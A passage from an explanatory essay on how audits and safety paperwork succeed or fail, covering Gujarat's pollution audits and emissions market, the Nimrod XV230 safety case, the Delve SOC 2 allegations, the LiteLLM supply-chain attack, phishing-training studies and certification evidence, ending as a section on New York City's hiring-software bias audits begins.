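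Pollution is unusually easy to check twice. Two technicians can take the same measurement at the same chimney, and a plant that pollutes heavily one week will probably still be doing so the next. A backcheck would work less well for locked exits, which a manager can open in a minute, or for threats against workers, which no instrument records. Financial auditors also need time to learn how a company's business works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

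The audit reform also relied on a regulator that sometimes punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Without such penalties, even accurate reports might not have reduced pollution.

Auditors have an incentive to report favourably on clients who choose and pay them. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited organisation hired the auditor directly, so they had no existing alternative to compare to see whether this incentive distorted reports, or by how much. The size of the distortion matters because a system in which auditors concealed a tenth of violations would need a less drastic remedy than one in which they concealed most of them.

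### Statewide adoption and the national rules

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, reports that the board approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. The new scheme included random assignment, rechecks by academic auditors and a fixed fee, which plants again pay themselves. J-PAL says that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither plants nor officials have any say in the choice. Neither organisation mentions a bonus for accuracy.

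These accounts of the rules come from two organisations with a stake in the study's success, and they do not show that audits in Gujarat are still accurate. A new round of independent backchecks could settle the question fairly cheaply.

India's National Clean Air Programme encouraged other states to copy the scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in guidance to regulators. 3ie attributes the reform in Gujarat partly to unusual local conditions, including a court that supervised pollution control, active citizens' groups, and broad agreement among industry and auditors that the old system was failing. Firms that are content with lenient audits have more reason to resist such a reform.

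On 29 August 2025, the national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules, which also assign auditors at random. Two law students argue in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that the rules have serious gaps. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails if a senior official approves the written reasons. This could correct a lenient audit, but it could also suppress an honest report on a well-connected plant. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. The rules also leave fees and the method of random assignment to later guidelines, according to *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025), so it is too early to say how closely they will follow the Gujarat model.

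The national system has been slow to start. In March 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to certify and register the auditors. In late May, the council was still telling applicants that forms would be "available soon".

### Continuous monitors and a market for emissions

An auditor who visits three times a year cannot see what a plant does on the other days. Gujarat has since had plants install continuous monitors, which send live readings of particulates to the board. In Surat, the board and the researchers used these readings to run a market for particulate emissions, which *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes as the world's first. The board limits total emissions, and each plant must hold enough permits to cover its own. A plant that pollutes less than its permits allow can sell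 its spare permits to one that pollutes more.

The researchers tested the market with another randomised trial, of around 300 plants. Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. These plants emitted 20% to 30% less than those outside the market, a result also reported in a 2023 draft. According to J-PAL, all the plants in the trial already had continuous monitors, and those outside the market remained subject to the ordinary pollution limits. Monitoring alone therefore can't explain the difference. The market put a price on every additional unit of pollution, including at plants that the board would never have bothered to punish.

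Even with monitors installed, readings regularly went missing, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board then ruled that any missing reading would count as a high one. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Greenstone told Think Global Health. A gap in the data, which could previously hide pollution without penalty, now used up permits. The state has since begun work on a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

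## The Nimrod safety case and safety paperwork

In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have to argue in advance that their equipment is acceptably safe for a stated use, because nobody can measure a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The argument and its supporting evidence are called a *safety case*. The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, had a completed safety case by 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

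The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary, where he concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the deaths.

### How a safety case is meant to work

Before 1974, British safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries, which regulators extended after accidents but which kept falling behind new technology. A safety case makes the operator responsible for identifying the dangers and explaining how it controls them. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, wanted operators to use safety cases to demonstrate to themselves that their work was safe. The Military Aviation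 Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, credits Cullen's ideas with shaping the approach.

A safety case starts with a list of hazards. For a lift, the most obvious hazard is a fall. The operator's main claim might be that the risk of a fall is acceptably low. The supporting argument would be that the lift hangs from several ropes, any one of which can hold it, and that a brake grips the rails if the lift moves too fast. The evidence might include strength tests on the ropes, a trial of the brake and maintenance records. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps. For example, damp in the shaft could corrode all the ropes at once, in which case the spare ropes add less protection than the operator assumed.

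Each hazard stays "open" in a log until the operator has shown that the risk is under control. The usual British standard is that a risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the lift changes or wears out, the operator must revise the argument. The written report records the argument only at one moment, much as some frontier AI developers' risk reports do for a particular model.

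### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet, an early jet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in 1969. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three stages of the aircraft's design. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct carrying hot air from the engines through a compartment that also contained fuel pipes. About ten years later, British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to the duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the duct could reach 400 degrees.

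XV230 had just refuelled in the air when the fire started. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely explanation was that a tank overflowed through a relief valve, and fuel ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped into the compartment and met the hot duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system to put it out.

Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the search short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment. The RAF's board of inquiry considered a leaking fuel coupling as likely as an overflow. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

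If the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft had broken. The valve released fuel as designed and the duct carried hot air as usual, so mechanics could have tested both and found no fault. The danger came from their positions relative to each other. A safety case should reveal that kind of problem, which a parts inspection can miss.

### How the safety case missed the danger

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

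BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. One of them, Hazard H73, was a fire caused by the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were outstanding. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

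The project team then had to deal with the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable", so nobody had to move the duct or protect the compartment. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone to the danger.

Anyone who compared the safety case with the aircraft would have found serious errors. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them in its manual.

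| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 |

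If the leak estimate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

Errors like these multiply. In a simplified model, the frequency of uncontrolled fires is

$$F=\lambda \times h \times q$$

where *λ* is how often fuel leaks into the compartment, *h* is the chance that it meets a hot duct and *q* is the chance that nothing puts the fire out. Suppose that engines take five minutes to start and a flight lasts six hours. Assuming that the duct is hot only during the start makes *h* 72 times too low. If a suppression system would put out nine fires in ten, counting one that does not exist makes *q* ten times too low. Together, these two mistakes make the estimated risk 720 times too low, even before any error in the leak rate. The flight times and the success rate are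 invented, but the first two errors in the table would combine in this way.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but this one was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose a fleet flies 400,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about one fire every 130,000 hours, or one every 13 years if the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year. The record was also weaker evidence because the Nimrod had changed. By the early 2000s it was older and was flying more missions, and mid-air refuelling had been possible for only part of its life.

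If BAE Systems deliberately hid the number of open hazards, its conduct was close to fraud. The project team and QinetiQ are much better examples of ritual verification, because they approved documents they had not read properly for an aircraft they already believed was safe. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and budget cuts at the Ministry of Defence, which had set a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years.

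Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber told the inquest officials had made mistakes in the hazard assessment, and that he called putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw". The coroner accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected this, arguing that the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure and that officials were not indifferent. His defence applies better to the ministry as a whole than to the people who produced the safety case, whose work he described as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

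### The review's criticisms and recommendations

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many were far too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports what he called a "thud factor". Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. The consultants might never have seen the aircraft, and the people who flew and repaired it had little or no say. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, very few people knew that their safety case existed. Staff could read it in full only on one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

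Another fault was that authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Diagrams can make this worse. Many safety cases use *goal structuring notation*, a chart with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, warned that complex coloured charts can impress readers so much that they become overconfident. He also described the "apologetic" safety case, in which people explain away each problem with a finished design because a redesign would cost too much.

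Auditors did not correct these faults, because they tended to check how a safety case was produced rather than whether it was right. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails". This is an example of Power's control of control, since the auditor checks the process that produced an argument about a machine's controls.

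Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He recommended one short document for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. He also proposed renaming it the "Risk Case", because the aim was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

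The ministry either never adopted all of Haddon-Cave's proposals or did not keep to them for long. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still calls the documents safety cases and defines them as arguments that a system "is safe", almost exactly the wording he wanted to replace. The quality of the documents matters more than their name, but the Authority's audits showed that people did not understand well how to develop and use a good safety case. The Authority also acknowledged that many safety cases were still collections of evidence with no argument connecting them.

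### Evidence that safety cases work

Supporters of safety cases reasonably reply that the people responsible in the Nimrod disaster did not use the method properly. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them well. Someone who has to write down why a fire is unlikely may notice that one of the reasons is false, and a reviewer can challenge a written claim more easily than an unspoken belief. The Military Aviation Authority argues that this kind of challenge will expose a weak case and lead to changes, while a strong case will survive it.

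The Nimrod case partly supports this view. BAE Systems listed the hot duct as a hazard and marked it as open, so a careful reader of its reports could have found the problem. But nobody identified overflow from the relief valve as a threat to the compartment, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back. A reviewer could not have found this threat from the reports alone and would have needed to know the aircraft and its history.

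This reply could also excuse every failure, since critics can always say after an accident that the safety case was a bad one. To support the method, its defenders would have to show that industries with safety cases have fewer accidents than they would under another system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them and did not test whether they worked.

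The effect of safety cases on safety is hard to measure in Britain's offshore industry. Serious accidents are rare there, and the rules introduced in 1992 applied to every installation, leaving no comparison group. The industry and its regulator also made many other changes after Piper Alpha.

Researchers could test part of the method without waiting for accidents. They could plant errors in a realistic safety case, such as a reference to a fire extinguisher that does not exist, and count how many reviewers find them, much as covert testers do at airports. Some reviewers could work only from the documents while others also inspected the equipment and talked to the crew, which would test Haddon-Cave's belief that operators should be involved. The Ministry of Defence could also count how often a safety case has led it to change a design or restrict the use of an aircraft, and it would be a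 bad sign if none ever had.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) offer an explanation for why organisations spend so much on documents like the Nimrod safety case. *Safety work* is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as training courses, risk assessments and audits. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may help prevent injuries, but organisations also do it for other reasons, so it can continue even when it prevents none.

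*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that attacks the paper, lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish:

- *Social* safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, as a manager does by opening a meeting with a safety message.
- *Demonstrated* safety work proves safety to outsiders, such as regulators or customers.
- *Administrative* safety work sets rules and follows them.
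- *Physical* safety work changes the workplace, for example by putting a guard on a saw.

The blog post objects that safety is about helping people to tackle risk, not about any of these. But a worker who tackles risk skilfully can still need a guard on the saw.

The Nimrod safety case was mostly demonstrated and administrative work. Physical work could have meant insulating the duct properly, fitting a fire suppression system or stopping mid-air refuelling until engineers had solved the problem. The documents could have led to any of these measures, but they failed because the people who approved them treated a signed report as the end of the task.

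Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling separates formal procedures from daily work. Rae and Provan add that carrying out the procedures is itself a job, done by specialists with their own goals. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) give this some support in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. The safety professionals they observed concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. They found physical changes harder to bring about, partly because line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a particular task was for. Observing how safety staff spend their time cannot establish how many injuries their work prevents.

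### Probative blindness

A hazard analysis can do harm if it reassures people without telling them much. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term *probative blindness* for an activity that gives people far more confidence in safety than its findings justify. They define it as occurring when someone carries out a specific safety activity, people intend or believe that it will provide new information, and decision makers' beliefs do not change as a result.

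They looked for such activities in four well-documented accidents. Before batteries on two Boeing 787 airliners overheated in January 2013, the battery maker had driven a nail through one cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to the others. The short circuit did not spread, and the company concluded that it never would. One successful trial is very weak evidence, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is consistent with the fault spreading up to 95% of the time.

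On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the pressure test worked but the crew misread it. Pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero, a sign that the cement seal was leaking. The crew decided that a squeezed pipe was producing a false reading, tried a different version of the test and treated its result as a pass. The well blew out and killed 11 people.

The remaining example of this kind is an Australian government scheme to insulate homes, during which four installers died. The industry told officials about the danger of electrocution. The officials then held workshops to draw up a register of risks, but the final version omitted training and workplace safety. Rae and Alexander joke that the exercise caused "retrograde probative amnesia", because the paperwork had obscured something the officials already knew. The fourth accident was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

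The Nimrod was not one of Rae and Alexander's cases, but it fits their definition fairly well. The safety case was a specific activity meant to find hazards, and the project team believed the aircraft was safe both before and after it. The Nimrod fits even if nobody expected the exercise to find anything. Rae and Alexander exclude activities that were never meant to reveal problems, but they make an exception when people expected to find nothing only because they believed there was nothing to find. The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was a belief of this kind.

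The concept also helps show where the process failed. For Hazard H73, BAE Systems' analysis was not completely blind, because its own records showed that the assessment was unfinished. The handover and sign-off created confidence despite that gap. For the overflowing fuel, the blindness began earlier, because the analysts had not identified the hazard at all.

A good test of a safe aircraft will also leave people's beliefs unchanged, so unchanged beliefs alone do not make a test blind. A better question is whether the result would have been different if the hazard had been present. Rae and Alexander avoid this problem by studying accidents, where the hazard clearly was present, but their study therefore cannot show how common blind activities are in organisations that have no accidents.

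### What safety audits correct

Safety audits usually end with a list of *corrective actions*. Some change the workplace, such as repairing a handrail, while others change a document, such as adding the handrail to an inspection form. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined the corrective actions that audits had asked organisations to take. There were 327 of them, according to *Do audits improve the safety of work*, a podcast episode about the research. According to Peter Bateman, the editor of the safety magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson's research found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and served more as a source of comfort.

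Corrective actions show what an audit was meant to change, but not whether the changes prevented injuries. A revised document can also matter. For example, a correct entry for the Nimrod's fire suppression system might have made a difference if somebody had acted on it. A signal that looks like an obvious warning after a disaster may have been one of hundreds of minor problems beforehand.

Other research has found that some safety inspections prevent injuries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not picked. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces, although the margin of error was wide. These inspectors looked at machines and working conditions and could fine employers for what they found, so the result is only weak evidence about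 whether audits of safety paperwork prevent injuries.

Hospitals use a different kind of audit, in which someone measures how doctors and nurses actually treat patients, compares the results with a standard and reports back to them. Noah Ivers and colleagues (2025) reviewed 292 studies of this method for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, and found that it usually improved care modestly. A comparable audit of the Nimrod would have involved looking inside the compartment and asking the crew when the duct was hot.

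## Security certificates for software companies

A hospital that keeps patient records on a software company's computers can rarely inspect those computers, so it usually asks for a *SOC 2 report*, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that helped hundreds of companies to obtain these reports, of supplying invented evidence and writing the accountants' conclusions in advance. Delve denies the accusations. Even an honest SOC 2 report gives less assurance than many buyers assume.

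### What the accountant examines

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which it updated in 2017 and supplemented with revised guidance in 2022, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026). The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity* (whether a system processes data correctly). An examination may cover one category or all five, so two companies with clean reports may have passed very different examinations.

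The criteria are general, and each company chooses its own *controls*, the specific measures it uses to meet them. If a criterion requires limits on who can see data, the company's control might be to close every departing employee's account within a day. For a *Type I* report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. For a *Type II* report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 people who left and compare each one's last day with the day their account was closed.

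The company describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant designs the tests, records the results and signs the opinion. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says that a SOC report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements and that only a licensed accountant may sign it. She stresses that the report is an opinion, not a certification, although many suppliers advertise it as a certification.

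Buyers want the report because a supplier with 500 customers cannot host 500 inspections. Many require it in their contracts, so a young software company may be unable to sell to large firms without it. The customer who accused Delve recalled that quite a few of these firms never looked at the report and "just tick some internal box". Buyers who don't read the report have no reason to prefer a careful audit to a cheap one.

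### What a clean report leaves open

A Type II report gives an accountant's opinion that certain controls worked during a certain period. It "was never meant to be a security guarantee", as the security specialist Jeff Brown says in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It does not cover systems outside the agreed scope or later changes, and it does not mean that the company obeys privacy law or could keep out a skilled hacker.

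Sampling adds some doubt even within the scope. If the accountant checks 25 of several hundred former employees and finds that all their accounts were closed on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level, and an intruder may need only one open account. A *penetration test*, in which hired hackers try to break in, is much more like a covert airport test than this sampling is, but a company can get a SOC 2 report without one.

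### The allegations against Delve

Two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Delve in 2023. It sold software that it said used AI to prepare companies for audits in days instead of months, and investors valued it at $300 million. In December 2025, hundreds of its customers were told by email that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public. One customer then compared notes with others and published the results in *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). The table lists the main allegations and how each would affect an audit if true.

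| What DeepDelver alleges | Effect on the audit, if true |
|---|---|
| Delve supplied ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three security drills for customers to accept | The evidence looks the same whether or not the company held the meeting, assessed its risks or ran the drill |
| Delve marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them | The records no longer separate secure laptops from insecure ones |
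| Draft reports contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before customers had described their systems | The conclusions cannot depend on the evidence, even if the evidence is genuine |
| Accounting firms signed the drafts without testing anything themselves | Nobody independent is left to catch the earlier faults |
| Delve offered each customer a public "trust page" listing security measures before the customer had done any work | Buyers who read only the page learn nothing about the company |

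Prewritten conclusions would do more damage than invented board minutes. An honest auditor could catch invented minutes by asking a director about the meeting. With prewritten conclusions, a company with excellent security and one with none would receive the same report, so a buyer would learn nothing from a pass.

The price should also have worried customers. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually offered a SOC 2 report, certification under the international security standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. That would pay the testers at most $30 an hour, even if everything else were free. According to DeepDelver, Delve then said that an automated scan would be enough in place of the test. Gujarat's plants likewise paid their auditors less than it cost to do the sampling honestly.

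If the allegations are true, Delve committed fraud rather than ritual verification. The buyers who demanded the reports and filed them unread would be the ones performing the ritual. DeepDelver admits that their own company, a Delve customer, also played a part by adopting policies it knew to be inaccurate and keeping quiet when Delve's software gave buyers false answers. Some buyers did ask to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to show them.

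### How much the leaked reports prove

Press accounts most often repeat the figure that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical text. DeepDelver reached it by searching for particular sentences, including one about security software on employees' devices. The figure therefore counts reports that contain a stock sentence and does not measure how much of each report was copied. Many small software companies use similar tools and could reasonably describe them in the same words.

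The 259 Type II reports are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, they all contained the same test results, and in each one the auditor had been unable to test certain controls because the company had suffered no security incidents, made no significant staff changes and lost no customers. Even if each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during its review period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 0.5%. All 259 reports also gave a result about security incidents under a control that concerned insurance, a mistake an auditor who had looked for an insurance policy would be unlikely to make.

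Delve's main answer is that it doesn't write audit reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that collects information and helps customers meet requirements. It says independent auditors reach the final opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. In a later statement, Delve said the accusations mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, left out more than 600 automated tests, and misrepresented policy templates that every such platform uses. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that the founders called the affair "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

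Templates are a reasonable explanation for identical policies, because a password rule does not have to be original, but a poor one for identical test results, which should describe what an auditor found at one company. A better defence is that the leaked files were drafts, as Delve's chief executive told customers in December. Auditors might have replaced the standard wording after doing their tests, but DeepDelver says they signed it unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would settle most of the dispute, regardless of who leaked the files or why.

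Delve has since offered its active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and has stopped all automation that touches auditors' work, according to a summary of *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. An innocent company might do the same to reassure its customers. But the repeat audits could serve as backchecks if auditors with no ties to Delve did them and someone published how often the new results differed from the old.

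### What the accounting profession has done

Accountants were worried about this market before the accusations became public. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), published on 1 February, described software vendors that promised reports within weeks or even hours and steered customers to small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an auditing firm, said that any five reports from some firms were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

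As with most audits, the company being examined pays for its SOC 2 report, which creates a conflict of interest. The vendor adds a second, because an accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor can lose them all by being strict. In April 2026, the AICPA's ethics staff warned in *SOC engagements*, published in the Journal of Accountancy, that accountants may lose their independence if a vendor sets their fees or deadlines, and that nobody may advertise a guaranteed clean result.

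The AICPA then changed its *peer review*, in which accounting firms examine each other's work, though its guidance on the change does not mention Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly quick audits, should compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the firm used identical risk assessments and tests for different clients, its work does not meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned, from June, to contact reviewers before they examined firms that do SOC 2 work.

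Comparing reports with each other is a sensible change, since a copied report can look normal by itself. It would be easy to evade, though, because a language model can reword one template in five ways. A reviewer who telephoned a few clients and asked what the auditor had tested would be harder to fool. Peer review also covers only licensed firms that are enrolled in it. DeepDelver alleges that Delve relied on Indian firms operating through empty American offices, and if any of those who signed the reports were unlicensed, it would be up to state authorities to stop them.

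Delve's business partners acted faster than any official body. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms. Corporate Compliance Insights noted that the allegations were still unproven.

### The attack on LiteLLM

Days after DeepDelver's post, hackers compromised LiteLLM, a product made by one of Delve's customers. Developers use this free software to connect their programs to AI models from different companies. According to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* (2026), the hackers inserted malicious code into certain versions of it in late March, reportedly using a developer's stolen credentials. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which hackers reach many victims at once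 through software they all trust.

One victim was Mercor, which provides training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor confirmed the breach in early April (Nolan, 2026) and told its contractors in June that the incident had affected their personal information (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). One lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. Another names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, Berrie AI, as defendants alongside Mercor.

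The breach is weak evidence that a fake audit let the hackers in. To prevent the attack, an honest auditor would have had to include the publishing of new versions in the scope, notice a weakness in how developers protected their credentials, and report it early enough for Berrie AI to fix it. If each step had a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, an honest audit would have had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the attack. These odds are invented, and the real ones could be higher. But careful companies also lose credentials, and an auditor who tests a sample of past events may miss the one that matters.

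Delve also had hundreds of customers. If 1% of software companies suffer a serious breach each year, about five breaches a year would be normal among 500 companies, even if their audits were honest. To show that Delve's methods made breaches more likely, an investigator would have to compare its customers with similar companies that used other auditors.

LiteLLM's chief executive announced that the company would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports through Vanta, a rival of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*).

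### Does phishing training work?

An honest audit can also confirm that a company uses a measure that does little good. Most companies that want a SOC 2 report train their staff to recognise *phishing*, fraudulent emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The auditor checks that employees completed the course, but completing it doesn't show that they are safer. Researchers have tested whether the training works in a large experiment.

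For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to receive no training or to see one of several kinds of lesson whenever they clicked on a link in one of the emails. Some lessons gave general advice, while others explained the warning signs in the email that had just fooled the employee. Some lessons were interactive.

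Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on an email about a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of all employees had clicked at least once.

An improvement of 1.7 points gives little protection when an attacker needs only one victim. If training cut the chance of a click from 10% to 8.3%, an attacker who emailed ten people would fool at least one of them 58% of the time, down from 65%. With a hundred recipients, the chance would exceed 99.9% with or without the training.

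About three-quarters of people spent a minute or less on the lesson page. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they chose to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers also found no sign that employees who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual course did better than those who had taken it long before. That comparison was not randomised, and because everyone had to take the course, it cannot show what would happen without it.

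The experiment covered one employer and measured clicks, not break-ins. Employees who never clicked never saw a lesson, so it did not test thorough training for everyone in advance. An earlier study of a different organisation had similar results. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that lessons shown after a click did not make people more resistant to phishing, and may have made them less so. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked better, because a few alert employees could warn the company about a new attack within minutes.

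### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Evidence on whether certification prevents breaches is limited and mixed, and none of the studies below concerns SOC 2. The closest is by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018), who studied American hospitals that attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic health records, which included a review of security risks. They compared these hospitals, before and after attestation, with similar hospitals that had not attested. Attesting hospitals suffered fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later, and attestation was not linked to deliberate theft by insiders.

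Other results are more favourable. The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. The certificate concentrates on a few technical measures, such as installing updates promptly, that block common attacks. However, companies that seek it may already be more careful than others, so the certificate probably accounts for only part of the difference.

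Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He argued that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a federal complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. Tom Van Goethem and colleagues (2014) built an online shop with deliberate flaws and paid several sellers of security seals to certify it, and each one missed more than half of the flaws.

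Evidence from the payment card industry supports both critics and defenders of certification. Assessors certified the American retailer Target under the industry's security standard in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Defenders can cite Verizon, whose investigators reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies they had examined over ten years fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. Verizon also found that about four in five companies failed an interim assessment between their yearly ones. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, roughly one in five of the breached companies should have been compliant, rather than none.

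This suggests that keeping to the standard helps, though investigators who know a company was hacked will look harder for lapses than an ordinary assessor does. It also suggests that a certificate may be accurate for only a small part of the year.

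## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Many large employers sort job applications with software, which may score CVs, rank people after an online test or recommend whom to interview. Software that learns from a company's past hiring can come to favour the kinds of people the company used to hire, and applicants rarely find out why they were rejected. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to have such tools independently audited for bias. The audit uses a simple calculation, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and a bad result does not oblige them to do anything.

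### What employers have to do

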